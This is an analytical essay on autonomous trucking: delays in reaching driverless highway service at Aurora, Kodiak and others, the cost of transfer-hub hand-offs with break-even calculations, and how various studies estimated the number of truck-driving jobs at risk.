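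The number of crews needed without beacons explains why Aurora thought this worth a lawsuit. A company could station crews along the route to set out triangles. A crew that leaves immediately and averages 60 miles an hour can travel ten miles in ten minutes, so it can cover 20 miles of highway, ten in each direction. Covering the route from Dallas to Houston, about 240 miles, would take 12 crews on duty whenever trucks were running. Aurora had five trucks operating in October 2025, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025). Setting out triangles is a trivial part of a driver's job, but the crews could have required more labor than automating the driving saved.

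### The companies that gave up

Uber was the first big company to leave, in 2018. The programs that followed tried most of the arrangements in Viscelli's list.

Starsky Robotics, a San Francisco startup, chose remote driving, the option he rated least likely. In June 2019 it ran a truck for 9.4 miles on Florida's Turnpike, in ordinary traffic, with nobody in the cab. The company closed in early 2020. Its founder, Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, later wrote that machine learning had improved more slowly than the industry expected, and that investors cared much more about new features than about the safety engineering needed to remove the driver.

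Locomation, in Pittsburgh, worked on pairs of trucks in which a human drove the first while the driver of the second rested. It shut down in early 2023. Embark, which had promoted transfer hubs alongside Uber, went public in late 2021 at a value of about $5 billion. It laid off most of its staff in March 2023 and sold itself that year for $71 million.

TuSimple got furthest. In December 2021 one of its trucks drove 80 miles on highways and surface streets, from a rail yard in Tucson to a distribution center in Phoenix, with no human aboard. Four months later another of its trucks, with a safety driver aboard, swerved into a concrete barrier on Interstate 10 because the software had acted on an outdated command. The company also faced leadership fights and federal inquiries into its ties to China. It announced the end of its American operations in December 2023 and later turned to animation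 and video games.

Waymo had been developing trucks since 2017. In July 2023 it put most of that work on hold to concentrate on taxis.

Not all of these cases are evidence that highway driving was hard. Funding for unprofitable technology companies became scarce in 2022, and TuSimple had problems unrelated to driving. But the cases do show that a single successful run proves little. Starsky and TuSimple had shown by 2019 and 2021, respectively, that a truck could drive the highway alone, yet neither reached regular service. A truck that had a serious failure once every 10,000 miles, which is a terrible rate, would still finish an 80-mile demonstration more than 99 times in 100. Over a year of full-time work, at 100,000 miles, it would fail about ten times.

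### Aurora between Dallas and Houston

Aurora began running driverless trucks on one route at the end of April 2025. Aurora's *Second Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) described the trucks as first operating in the daytime and in clear weather. They began driving at night in July.

About two weeks after the launch Paccar, which makes the Peterbilt trucks Aurora was using, asked for a person back in the driver's seat because the vehicles contained prototype parts. Aurora replied that its system didn't need one, and complied. It has continued to count these miles as driverless, on the ground that the observer does not drive. The growth looks like this:

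| Date | Driverless miles to date, by Aurora's count | Routes and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| End of June 2025 | Over 20,000 | Dallas–Houston, clear days |
| Late October 2025 | Over 100,000 | Night driving and Fort Worth to El Paso added |
| End of January 2026 | Over 250,000 | Rain, fog and heavy wind added, and El Paso to Phoenix |
| June 2026 | 440,000 | Next generation of trucks about to start |

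The October figure is from FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso*, the January figure from Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026), and the June figure from Paxton.

Two things in this record support the view that highway driving was easy. First, Aurora added routes quickly once it had one. *Aurora Innovation Hits 250K Incident-Free Miles* lists ten by early 2026, in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona, although Aurora seems to count each direction separately. The company credits the "self-similarity" of the interstates, meaning that one stretch is much like another. Second, Aurora says its trucks had caused no collisions.

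Bad weather constrained Aurora's driverless running in Texas about 40 percent of the time in 2025, so for most of that year Aurora had automated highway driving only in good weather. Monthly mileage also stopped rising. From early October to the end of January the trucks added about 40,000 miles a month, and they kept to roughly that rate through the spring, after Aurora had cut the number of driverless trucks from ten to free up capacity to test new routes. A long-haul driver commonly covers about 100,000 miles a year, so Aurora's driverless trucks were doing the work of about five drivers. In the second quarter of 2026 the company took in $2 million and lost $270 million, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026).

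To get around Paccar's requirement for observers, Aurora bought trucks from another maker, International, and had a contractor, Roush, fit them with its equipment. Aurora (2026) announced in July that this second fleet was on the road without a person behind the wheel. Urmson told analysts that month that the company had 25 trucks operating, including "a handful" of the new Internationals. Only the Paccar trucks needed observers, so perhaps half a dozen trucks had empty cabs, more than a year after the launch. Aurora expected to have about 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026, and Roush was due to reach a rate of 1,000 trucks a year in October.

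Paccar said in July that it still had no plans to remove drivers from its trucks. Volvo, whose trucks also carry Aurora's system, plans to start driverless operations in the first quarter of 2027. Waabi, which is also building on Volvo trucks, missed its target of running without a driver by the end of 2025. All of these companies needed a truck whose maker would back its use without a driver, and the software firms could not supply one on their own.

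### Sand

Kodiak looked for an easier place to begin. Its chief executive, Don Burnette, who co-founded Otto, the company behind the beer run, had always planned to haul long-distance freight. But Kodiak's first driverless trucks went to work in December 2024 in the Permian Basin, the oil region of West Texas and New Mexico, hauling the sand that drillers pump underground to hold open cracks in the rock.

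The customer, Atlas Energy Solutions, owns the trucks. They drive slowly on private roads, where they can carry heavier loads, as MarketBeat's *Kodiak AI CEO* notes. The few other people on those roads mostly work there. There were two trucks at the start of 2025 and ten by the end of September, according to Kodiak's *best of 2025*. By the end of September 2026, 37 trucks had done about 58,000 hours of paid work with nobody in the cab, according to CFi.CN's *Kodiak安全报告更新 2026推IKEA无人高速货运* (2026), a Chinese financial site's summary of Kodiak's latest safety report. Aurora's 440,000 miles would take about 7,300 hours at 60 miles an hour, so the sand trucks have worked several times as many hours as the highway trucks.

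Kodiak has been trying to move from sand roads to the interstate. Kodiak (2026) describes a separate safety case for each operating environment, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the truck is safe enough there. The company does not treat its sand-road driving as proof that its trucks can handle highways. It publishes the share of the highway case that is materially complete, which was 84 percent in February 2026, 86 in April, 91 in July, 93 in August and, according to CFi.CN, 99 at the end of October. Kodiak measures this progress itself, and the remaining items are not necessarily small.

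Kodiak's first highway loads without an observer are to be IKEA's, on the Dallas–Houston run. The company already has customers waiting. *Kodiak announces historic order for driverless trucks* (Guthrie, 2026) reported an agreement in October to put 75 trucks into service with DTL Transport. But on December 1, *Inside Kodiak AI's push toward driverless long-haul freight* (Fisher, 2026) still described Kodiak as nearing its highway debut, although its driverless trucks had been hauling sand for almost two years.

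### The taxis

Waymo's cars gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Even if every ride had been only a mile long, Waymo would have passed Aurora's total for its first 14 months in about nine days.

The order of Waymo's own rollout is more informative, because the company opened rides to the public on streets five years before it did so on freeways. Its employees began riding without a driver on Phoenix freeways in January 2024. The public still could not do so in July 2025, by which time Waymo's cars had covered 100 million driverless miles. Public freeway rides began in November 2025 in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area.

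The location of taxi passengers can explain why Waymo started in cities, but not why it took so long to open freeways. Trips to an airport, or from San Francisco to San Jose, are much slower on side streets, so Waymo had a strong commercial reason to open freeways sooner. It also had the same engineers, sensors and money for both kinds of road, so comparing its progress on each is more informative than comparing a rich taxi company with a struggling truck startup.

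The taxis don't prove that streets would be easier for a *truck*. A tractor pulling a 53-foot trailer swings wide to turn right, and its rear wheels cut the corner. The best evidence for trucks is what Aurora does at the ends of its routes. Its trucks already drive seven miles of surface streets to and from the highway in Houston, according to Aurora's *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026), and by spring 2026 it was testing weigh stations and truck-stop fueling with people aboard. A sand route it planned for another customer, Detmar, runs 60 miles, with 48 on Interstate 20 and 12 on other roads.

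So driverless trucks began using the wide streets near the interstate, which freight trucks need most often, at about the same time as the highway. This fits Urmson's "differently hard" better than it fits the hub plan, but it is little evidence about deliveries in the middle of Dallas.

### What made a road easy

Comparing the places where driverless vehicles have gone into regular service helps show what the forecasters left out. Those places include mines, since Komatsu put driverless haul trucks to work at a Chilean copper mine in 2008.

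| Place | Speed | Strangers on the road | If the vehicle simply stops | Start of regular service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine roads | Low | Almost none | Work pauses | 2008 |
| City streets (taxis) | Low to medium | Many | Traffic backs up | 2020 |
| Oil-field roads | Low | Few | Other trucks wait | 2024 |
| Interstates (trucks) | High | Few, but fast | Risk of a high-speed crash | 2025 |

Viscelli's interviewees, who thought automated city driving was decades away, were ranking roads by the third column. By that measure, the interstate should be much easier than the city. The fourth column better explains why the interstate came last, and it affects how hard safety is to prove as well as how much harm a failure can do. A taxi company can let its cars drive cautiously while it learns, and collect evidence from thousands of small hesitations. A highway developer has to show beforehand that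 its truck will almost never need to stop in a lane, and its trucks encounter unusual situations less often.

Hardware can delay driverless trucks even when the software is ready. Paccar objected to parts of the truck, which held up trucks whose software Aurora considered ready. Timing also depends on commercial interest, which the table has no column for. Driverless trucks could probably have run on oil-field roads well before 2024 if a company with a working system had been interested in hauling sand.

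If "easy" means whatever developers managed first, the claim that automation starts with the easiest part can never be wrong. The claim does hold up in a weaker form, since Aurora began with clear days on one road and Kodiak began by hauling sand. But the prediction people made in 2018 was about highways and streets, and they based it on how complicated the driving was.

It is fairer to apply the table to something that hasn't happened yet, such as automating the backing of trucks into docks. Woodrow left this task out of Uber's plan, and it is complicated for a computer. But the truck moves at walking pace, the people around it work for the shipper or the receiver, and if the software can't handle a situation, the truck can stop and wait for one of them. By every column except complexity, backing up to a dock should be easier to automate than interstate driving was. A person would still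 have to couple the air lines and sign for the load.

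## What the hand-offs between driverless and human-driven trucks cost

Compared with a direct trip, sending a load through two transfer hubs adds two local legs, two trailer swaps, and an inspection of the driverless truck before it leaves. A local driver may also have to return without a load. If either the local driver or the expensive driverless truck is late, the other sits idle.

A hub can skip the trailer swap if the local driver climbs into the self-driving tractor and drives it to the customer by hand. The consultancy Deloitte described both methods in early 2021. Changing drivers is simpler than changing tractors, but the self-driving tractor, with its costly sensors, then spends hours on streets and in customers' yards, where it saves nothing.

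Lior Ron of Waabi, who calls this the highway trap, told FreightWaves that the local legs add "$200 to $300 on both sides". He sells the alternative, so the figure needs checking. The American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI), the trucking industry's own research body, surveys carriers about their costs every year. ATRI (2026) put the average cost of running a truck in 2025 at a record $2.336 a mile, including the driver, fuel, equipment, repairs and insurance. That comes to about $93 an hour if a truck averages 40 miles an hour over its working time.

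At that rate, $200 to $300 pays for a truck and driver for two to just over three hours. A local driver who covers 30 miles each way, couples a trailer and waits a while at the dock could easily use that much. A driver with a short trip, a trailer ready at both ends and another load to take back might need half that time. Ron's figure looks fair for a new network with little freight, but high for a busy one.

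### The break-even distance

Hubs pay when the saving on the highway is larger than the added cost at the two ends. If m is the number of highway miles, s the saving on each mile and h the added cost at each end, hubs pay when

m × s > 2h

so the break-even distance is 2h / s. The table gives it in miles, to the nearest five, across Ron's range.

| Saving per highway mile | $200 an end | $250 an end | $300 an end |
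|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 800 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| $0.80 | 500 | 625 | 750 |
| $1.03 | 390 | 485 | 585 |

If Ron meant $200 to $300 for both ends together, every distance in the table halves.

The last row shows what a carrier spends on the driver. FleetOwner's *Trucking operational costs hit record $2.336 per mile, ATRI reports* (2026) gives about 82 cents a mile in wages and 21 cents in benefits. Even if the self-driving system were free, saving only the driver's wages and benefits would not cover Ron's middle figure on a highway leg shorter than about 485 miles.

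Dallas to Houston is about 240 miles. If the hand-off at each end costs $250, a driverless truck would have to save $2.08 a mile to cover both. Running a truck in the South-Central states, the cheapest region in ATRI's survey, costs $2.23 a mile in total, so the driverless truck would have to run almost for free.

### Aurora's prices

Aurora sells driverless trucking in two ways. Under "transportation as a service", it runs and insures the truck and hauls the load. Under "driver as a service", the customer buys and manages the truck and pays Aurora by the mile for the driving. Aurora is aiming for more than $2 a mile for the first and more than 85 cents for the second, according to 中财网's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), a Chinese report on its second-quarter results. Its current haulage customers intend to switch to driver as a service in 2027, Trucking Dive reported, and Aurora expects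 to earn more from it.

Aurora's finance chief compared the 85 cents with about $1 a mile for a human driver, according to MarketBeat's (2026) summary of the remarks. Using ATRI's newer figure of $1.03, the customer saves at most 18 cents a mile. That is $43 on a Dallas–Houston trip, or about $21 for each hand-off, enough to pay for 14 minutes of a truck and driver. At Ron's $250 an end, a trip would have to be about 2,800 miles to break even, roughly the drive from New York to Los Angeles.

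However, Deloitte estimated that a driverless truck could also cover up to 1,200 miles a day, compared with about 600 for a lone human driver. In ATRI's *Analysis of the Operational Costs of Trucking* (2026), buying or leasing the truck costs 28 cents a mile, for trucks that average about 86,000 miles a year. Doubling that annual mileage would save 14 cents a mile if the truck wore out no faster, which is a generous assumption.

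But a self-driving truck costs $50,000 to $100,000 more than an ordinary one, according to McKinsey's *Will autonomy usher in the future of truck freight transportation?* Spread over five years at the doubled mileage, the extra price is 6 to 12 cents a mile. The customer then saves 20 to 26 cents a mile, and the break-even distance is still between 1,900 and 2,500 miles.

Aurora could charge less on a hub route, since its price need not track its costs. Shippers of fresh food might also pay extra for faster delivery, which the formula leaves out. The trip from Fort Worth to Phoenix is over 1,000 miles and takes more than 15 hours, so a lone driver has to stop for the night. Aurora (2025) said its trucks could halve the transit time on runs like this. But at $250 an end, this route would need to gain about 50 cents a mile from some source, and the subscription provides at most half of that.

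The 85-cent price makes much more sense without a hub, because the customer then saves money from the first mile. Aurora is moving in that direction. In its letter to shareholders for the first quarter of 2026, it expected to earn most of the year's revenue on runs between customers' own facilities. MarketBeat reported that its trucks are due to run a 60-mile sand route for Detmar for more than 20 hours a day. That route is too short for a hub, but it can work because Aurora is preparing its trucks to operate inside Detmar's yards, which leaves no local leg to pay for.

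### Two studies that favor hubs

Researchers at Georgia Tech modeled hub networks in far more detail than a single formula allows and found large savings on quite short trips. In *Optimizing Freight Operations for Autonomous Transfer Hub Networks*, Dalmeijer and Van Hentenryck (2021) started with a week of real orders from Ryder, the leasing and logistics company, in seven southeastern states. They picked the 494 orders in which a truck made one delivery and came home empty. These made up 24 percent of the orders and accounted for 53 percent of the empty miles.

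They then placed 17 hubs in the areas where Ryder's trucks most often joined the highway, and compared the cost of shipping each order by direct truck and through the hubs. The hubs looked cheaper for 437 orders. A scheduling program assigned those orders to 50 driverless trucks to minimize empty driving. It allowed half an hour to load or unload a trailer and let pickup times shift by up to an hour.

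With driverless miles 25 percent cheaper than human-driven ones, the network cost 27 percent less than Ryder's direct trips. With 30 hubs and driverless miles 40 percent cheaper, it cost 40 percent less. It still saved 10 percent when driverless and human-driven miles cost the same, because a truck without a driver doesn't have to go home and can wait at a hub or take a nearby load. As a result, the driverless trucks ran empty for 33 percent of their miles, compared with 50 percent for Ryder's direct trips.

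The loads in this study traveled only about 220 miles on average, well below any distance in the table above. Part of the reason is the choice of orders. If a truck comes back empty, the carrier pays for two miles of driving for every mile it moves the load, so a driverless truck that finds a return load saves far more per loaded mile than the driver's pay. An ordinary long-haul truck usually looks for another load near where it drops off the first, so it has less to gain.

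The cost of the hand-offs matters as much. Dalmeijer and Van Hentenryck measured all costs in miles, so they counted the time a trailer swap took but charged nothing for the swap, the yard or the inspection. They charged the ordinary rate per mile for the local legs, plus an allowance for empty driving. At ATRI's current rate of $2.336 per mile, the local legs at both ends together cost about $209 a load, less than half of Ron's middle figure.

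We can use their mileage to calculate how much the hand-offs could cost before the savings disappeared. At ATRI's rate, the 437 direct trips cost about $452,000. The driverless part of the hub network, with its 25 percent discount, costs about $238,000. That leaves $214,000 for everything at the ends, which is $489 a load, or about $245 an end. This is within Ron's range of $200 to $300, so if he is right, hubs roughly break even on loads the researchers chose because they suited hubs. A carrier could still save by sending only the best of those loads through hubs.

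Ryder funded the research with a gift. It had already supplied human-driven trucks for Embark's hand-offs, so it had a stake in the results.

Three years later, *Optimizing Autonomous Transfer Hub Networks* (Lee, Dalmeijer and colleagues, 2024) extended the model to the whole country, using 6,842 Ryder loads over four weeks and 100 hubs at existing truck stops. The network saved 20 to 37 percent, depending on the number of driverless trucks and on whether their miles were 25 or 40 percent cheaper. Most of the benefit came from the first 100 trucks. With only 50 hubs, the network still saved nearly 20 percent.

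Raising the time to load or unload a trailer from zero to two hours reduced the savings only modestly, since the program sent fewer loads through the hubs. But this test mainly measures the effect on the truck's schedule, because in this model too a longer stop adds nothing to labor costs. The savings also depend on coordination. When each state had its own trucks, which had to return before taking another load, the savings fell to between 13 and 21 percent. When the program could plan only one day ahead, it sent far fewer loads through the hubs. Ryder helped fund this study too, along with the National Science Foundation, and the orders again had empty return trips.

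These studies are good evidence that driverless trucks can cut empty driving and that a computer can schedule a national network. They can't show what a hand-off costs, because the researchers assumed that number.

### What the consultants found

McKinsey did count the cost of hand-offs, including the detour to the hub, the check before departure, the trailer swap and the more expensive local legs, all of which arise on every trip, however long. It concluded that hubs are unlikely to be economical on routes under 100 miles, and that routes of 200 to 400 miles will become economical only as the trucks and their remote support get cheaper. Beyond 1,500 miles, it thought a driverless truck could cost 42 percent less per mile to own and run.

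The 42 percent saving is ambitious. At ATRI's average, it comes to 98 cents a mile, nearly the whole cost of the driver, and the carrier would still have to buy the self-driving system and pay people to monitor it. McKinsey expected lower fuel use and fewer crashes to help, and its favorable comparison is for the years after 2035. McKinsey presented the work as its own analysis and named no sponsor.

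Deloitte estimated a saving of 30 percent or more per mile. It started from ATRI's 2018 cost of $1.821 a mile and another study's estimate of $1.26 for the driverless highway leg, about 31 percent less. Adding the human-driven local legs and subtracting some fuel barely changed the result, which suggests that Deloitte thought the local legs were cheap or the fuel savings large. At today's costs, 30 percent is about 70 cents a mile. If that saving didn't already include the hand-offs, Ron's figure of $250 for each end would make the break-even distance a little over 700 miles.

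Deloitte's more useful estimate is that hubs would automate about three-quarters of trucking miles but only a third of loads. This implies that loads using hubs travel at least six times as far, on average, as other loads. Hubs could therefore automate most long-haul driving and still leave out two-thirds of loads. A developer that wants a shipper's short loads as well as its long ones needs trucks that can drive on local streets. Deloitte also named no sponsor, but it tested the model's results with self-driving truck companies and thanked those that had built relationships with its team.

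### When a niche lasts

The break-even formula shows when a niche is worth opening, but how long it lasts also depends on what it would cost to have the machine do the rest of the job. For trucks, that includes driving the streets slowly, getting remote help when stuck, and each load's share of the cost of developing the software and proving it safe. If X is this cost and H is the total cost of the hand-offs, both measured against the cost of a driver who stays with the truck, the niche opens when the highway saving is more than H and lasts until X falls below H.

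Suppose a load travels 1,500 highway miles and going driverless saves 50 cents a mile, or $750 in total. If the hand-offs cost $500, the hub trip is $250 cheaper than using a human driver all the way. Once the truck can handle both ends itself for $400, skipping the hubs is cheaper still. If the hand-offs cost only $100, the hub trip saves $650. The truck would then have to get much better at streets and docks, handling both ends for less than $100, before it made sense to skip the hubs.

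Expensive hand-offs therefore reduce the number of loads worth sending through a niche and give developers more reason to automate the rest of the job. This is a problem for truckload hubs, but mostly not for parcel and less-than-truckload carriers, which already change drivers at their sorting terminals, so replacing the highway driver adds almost nothing to H. Ron drew the same contrast, pointing out that a less-than-truckload carrier mostly owns its hubs and doesn't have to coordinate with other companies.

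Such a carrier would gain little from a highway truck that could also drive to a customer's door, because each trailer holds freight for dozens of customers. It would still need its terminals even if computers mastered city driving. Local drivers might still lose their jobs, but to a different machine and for separate reasons. By this rule, these carriers should keep using highway-only trucks the longest. They are also a good first market. ATRI found that in 2025 only they and the very largest fleets had healthy profit margins.

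For full truckloads, the answer can differ from one warehouse to the next. McKinsey expects trucks to bypass hubs gradually between 2027 and 2040, starting with distribution centers close to the highway, and suggests that fleets move their centers closer to it. Each such move lowers X. Some people Deloitte interviewed doubted that customers' sites would be ready to receive driverless trucks any time soon, and X stays high wherever nobody at the dock can handle one. An existing hub may also stay open longer than the formula implies, because its owner has already paid to build it and only needs to cover the running costs.

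The same comparison applies wherever people and machines share a job, including office work. In trucking, it doesn't support the idea that a niche lasts simply because the rest of the job is hard to automate. Full-truckload hubs also need cheap hand-offs, and at Ron's prices they would struggle on most routes even if computers never learned to drive in a city.

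## How many driving jobs the forecasts put at risk

Hand-off costs determine which loads are worth sending through a hub, but most forecasters of job losses left them out. They estimated how many drivers do work that a self-driving truck could take over. Since 2013 their estimates have ranged from about 30,000 American drivers to well over a million, and some commentators have gone above three million. The forecasters disagreed about the technology, but much of the range comes from what they counted. Some counted everyone with a certain job title, some counted only the drivers in certain parts of the industry, and one team counted hours.

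### Everyone with the job title

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the economist Carl Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne estimated how likely computers were to take over each of 702 American occupations. They first hand-labeled 70 occupations they felt sure about. A job got a 1 if they thought existing equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not.

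They then used the 70 labels to train a classifier, a program that learns from examples how to sort new cases. Its inputs were nine ratings from a Labor Department database. The ratings covered things Frey and Osborne expected computers to find hard, such as finger dexterity, originality and negotiation. For each occupation the classifier produced a score, f, and converted it into a probability:

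P = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶠ)

A score of 0 gives a probability of one-half, and the probability approaches 1 as the score rises. Heavy-truck drivers have a probability of 0.79, which corresponds to a score of about 1.3.

None of the nine ratings measures driving. Frey and Osborne labeled taxi drivers and light-truck drivers automatable but did not label heavy-truck drivers. The 0.79 therefore depends on how closely a trucker's ratings resemble those of the jobs they labeled, including dishwashers and meter readers.

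Frey and Osborne put every occupation with an automation probability above 0.7 in a high-risk group. Their best-known result, that 47 percent of American employment was at risk, is the share of workers in that group. The count includes or excludes whole occupations, so it covers every heavy-truck driver, at 0.79, but no light-truck drivers, at 0.69. The 0.79 is the estimated probability that the occupation could be automated, not the share of its drivers who will lose their jobs.

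The White House Council of Economic Advisers also based its estimate on the whole occupation. In December 2016 it suggested that autonomous vehicles could replace more than 80 percent of the country's 1.7 million tractor-trailer drivers within two decades, according to Transport Topics' *Researchers Ponder Effects of Automation on Drivers*. That is roughly 1.4 million people, including drivers who rarely use interstates.

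Some of the larger numbers come from misreading job categories. According to Land Line's *Research undermines panic of automation displacing trucking jobs*, Gittleman and Monaco traced the "three million truckers" of news stories to a federal category that also covers delivery-van drivers and people who sell goods along a route. Only 1.7 million people in that category drove heavy trucks in 2016. The "two million" figure is no more reliable, because sources use it for different groups. Viscelli used 2.1 million for the number of heavy-truck drivers in the United States, while Work Truck reported a forecast of more than two million displaced drivers in the United States and Europe combined.

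### What else is in the job

Frey and Osborne's critics objected that computers take over tasks, and that most jobs contain several. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, re-estimated the risk to account for differences in what people with the same job title do. Across 21 member countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, they found that an average of 9 percent of jobs were automatable, ranging from 6 percent in Korea to 12 percent in Austria. Arntz and colleagues attributed the gap between their estimate and Frey and Osborne's to the fact that jobs in supposedly high-risk occupations often include much work that is hard to automate.

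Gittleman and Monaco report that more than 80 percent of tractor-trailer jobs require medium or heavy physical strength, mainly for loading and unloading. They found no widespread testing of machines that could do that work.

The objection to Frey and Osborne is fair, but a count of automatable jobs can also understate job losses. Suppose a carrier has 100 drivers who each spend half the week on the highway and half on streets and at docks, and driverless trucks take over the highway driving. A count like Arntz and colleagues' would put none of the 100 jobs at risk, because every driver still has half a job to do. But the carrier can now give the remaining work to 50 drivers and let the other 50 go.

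The hub plan would work much like this, so a forecast for trucking needs data on how drivers divide their time between the highway and everything else. Nobody had good data on that in 2018, so forecasters used the closest available substitutes, the distance trucks travel or the kind of freight they carry.

### Drivers on long hauls

In *Automation Isn't About to Make Truckers Obsolete*, Gittleman and Monaco (2019) based their estimate on long-haul driving because developers were focusing on the interstate. A federal survey of truck use showed that roughly a quarter of heavy trucks ran hauls of more than 200 miles, so they put a quarter of heavy-truck drivers, or about 450,000, at risk. Later researchers who cite their journal article give its upper limit as 400,000. A quarter of 1.7 million is 425,000, so the two figures probably differ because they start from slightly different counts of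 drivers.

The survey dated from 2002, and a quarter of trucks isn't necessarily a quarter of drivers. A bigger problem is that the forecast limited Level 4 trucks to long highway hauls. Counting losses only from Level 4 trucks was reasonable, because nobody was testing a Level 5 truck. But a truck that can drive both the interstate and the three miles of industrial road to a particular warehouse is also at Level 4, with a larger operating domain.

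According to Land Line, the focus on long hauls came from the business models of companies such as Starsky and Waymo. Both had pulled back from trucking by the end of 2023.

Viscelli divided the trucking industry by kind of freight and found four segments with long stretches of highway, few tasks besides driving, and companies big enough to buy driverless trucks and learn to run them. To estimate the number of drivers in the two truckload segments, he added up the revenue of the largest carriers, as listed in the trade press, and divided it by the typical revenue per driver. He calculated revenue per driver from carriers that haul only one kind of freight.

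| Segment | Calculation | Drivers at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Truckload, ordinary enclosed trailers | $30.5 billion ÷ $174,000 a driver | 175,000 |
| Truckload, refrigerated | $7.6 billion ÷ $209,000 a driver | 36,000 |
| Less-than-truckload, highway legs | 40 percent of 127,000 drivers | 51,000 |
| Parcel, highway legs | UPS and FedEx tractors not needed for less-than-truckload freight | 32,000 |
| Total | | 294,000 |

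The truckload segments total 211,000 jobs. The 40 percent figure, for the share of less-than-truckload drivers who work between terminals, is less certain than the others. The people Viscelli spoke to gave estimates from 20 to 45 percent, depending on the company.

His total is lower than Gittleman and Monaco's partly because he counted only large carriers, 86 of them in the biggest segment, and left out the private fleets of companies that haul their own goods. He excluded small carriers because they would struggle to afford driverless trucks, but he also expected that many of them would have to cut wages or go out of business once the large carriers had cheaper trucks. So his figure of 294,000 is best read as the number of jobs at companies likely to buy driverless trucks, which is smaller than the number that driverless trucks could eliminate.

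The best-known estimate for the highway niche also includes jobs that require some driving off the highway. More than a quarter of its total, 83,000 jobs, belongs to less-than-truckload and parcel drivers, who run from one terminal to another. Viscelli expected driverless trucks to replace them once the trucks could drive the few miles between an interstate exit and a terminal.

### Counting hours

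Researchers at the University of Michigan and Carnegie Mellon University assessed the effect of driverless trucks on operator-hours instead of the number of drivers, according to Axios' *Automation could send long-haul truckers driving into the sunset* (2022). Operator-hours are the hours of a driver's time that a shipment takes, including legally required rest on the road.

They used a 2017 federal survey in which about 60,000 businesses reported 5.9 million shipments. They kept the shipments that went by truck for more than 150 miles, nearly 1.5 million of them, and weighted each one so that the sample represented the whole country. Then they ran the trips through Google Maps and counted any stretch averaging at least 50 miles an hour as highway and the rest as streets. For most trips they knew only the metropolitan area at each end, so they measured from the center of one to the center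 of the other. This probably overstates the street driving, since many warehouses are at the edge of town, next to the interstate.

Next they applied the limit of 11 hours of driving followed by 10 hours off. Suppose a trip has U hours on streets, half at each end, and T hours on the highway. On the first day the driver has

D = 11 − U / 2

hours left for the highway after the first street leg. If T is no more than D, the highway takes T operator-hours. If it is more, the highway takes

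T + 10 × ⌈(T − D) / 11⌉

operator-hours, where the half-brackets mean "round up to a whole number". In words, every extra day on the highway adds a ten-hour rest. If the final street leg doesn't fit into the last day, the street hours get a rest added too.

On a trip with 2 hours of street driving and 15 hours of highway driving, the driver spends an hour getting to the interstate and can drive 10 more hours that day. The other 5 highway hours fall on the next day, so the formula adds one 10-hour rest to the highway portion, which then takes 25 operator-hours. The last day's 5 hours of highway and 1 hour of streets fit without another rest, so the streets take 2 operator-hours. The highway therefore accounts for 25 of the 27 operator-hours, or 93 percent, compared with 15 of the 17 driving hours, or 88 percent.

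Counting rest makes sense for measuring how long a load occupies a driver who can't go home. It is less useful for estimating how many drivers the industry needs, because local drivers also take ten hours off, which the formula doesn't count. Both percentages also leave out waiting, inspections and paperwork, which people would mostly still do in a hub network. If Viscelli is right that driving fills only about half of many drivers' working time, the trip above also involves about 17 hours of other work, and highway driving accounts for 15 of about 34 working hours.

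| How the same trip is measured | Share at risk with hubs | Share at risk door-to-door |
|---|---|---|
| Driving and required rest | 25 of 27 hours (93%) | 27 of 27 hours (100%) |
| Driving only | 15 of 17 hours (88%) | 17 of 17 hours (100%) |
| All work, if half of it isn't driving | 15 of 34 hours (44%) | 17 of 34 hours (50%) |

The last row assumes that drivers still do the other work. If warehouse staff take it over, a door-to-door truck removes all 34 hours from the driver's job.

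The Michigan and Carnegie Mellon researchers thought the other work mattered less. They interviewed a handful of drivers, who saw no major barrier to driverless trucks on the highway and said they mostly called for help when something broke. The researchers concluded that long-haul work had effectively become a single task. That contradicts Gittleman and Monaco, and the evidence for it is weak because the sample was small and drawn from connected drivers. The first drivers the researchers approached had podcasts or YouTube channels about trucking, and those drivers introduced the others.

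They were more careful about where the trucks would run. They built up four scenarios, each including the one before:

1. If driverless trucks run only in the southern states where companies were testing them, they affect 10 percent of long-haul operator-hours.
2. If they also run in every other state from April to September, they affect more than half.
3. If they also take trips of more than 500 miles all year round, that adds another 33 percent.
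4. If they run everywhere, all year, the total reaches 94 percent.

The last scenario requires no more street-driving ability than the first, but the truck has to handle snow and ice, regulators in more states have to allow it, and hubs have to be profitable on hauls barely longer than 150 miles. Profitability at that distance looks doubtful at the hand-off prices Ron quotes. The researchers thought driverless trucks might make financial sense at around 100 miles, so their 94 percent figure is a better guide to what the trucks could do than to what carriers would buy.

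They did not directly forecast job losses, because so many long-haul drivers are self-employed that nobody has a good count, but they did convert the shares into rough numbers. Estimates of the long-haul workforce ranged from about 300,000 to the 550,000 used in a model for the US Department of Transportation. Ten percent of the lower figure is 30,000, and 94 percent of the higher one is 517,000, about 17 times as many. Uncertainty about the number of drivers accounts for less than a factor of two, and the operating domain accounts for the rest.

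Axios led with the top of the range, reporting that automation could replace more than 90 percent of highway trucking and affect as many as 500,000 drivers.

### If the trucks leave the highway

All of the highway forecasts assume that automation ends at about the interstate exit or a terminal close to it. *Preparing U.S. Workers and Employers for an Autonomous Vehicle Future* (Groshen, Helper and colleagues, 2018) also covers automation beyond that point. Erica Groshen had previously run the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Securing America's Future Energy commissioned the work and supplied its adoption scenarios, which have three phases. In the first, technology assists a driver who stays in the truck. In the second, some trips or parts of trips need no driver. In the third, most trips on nearly all routes need none.

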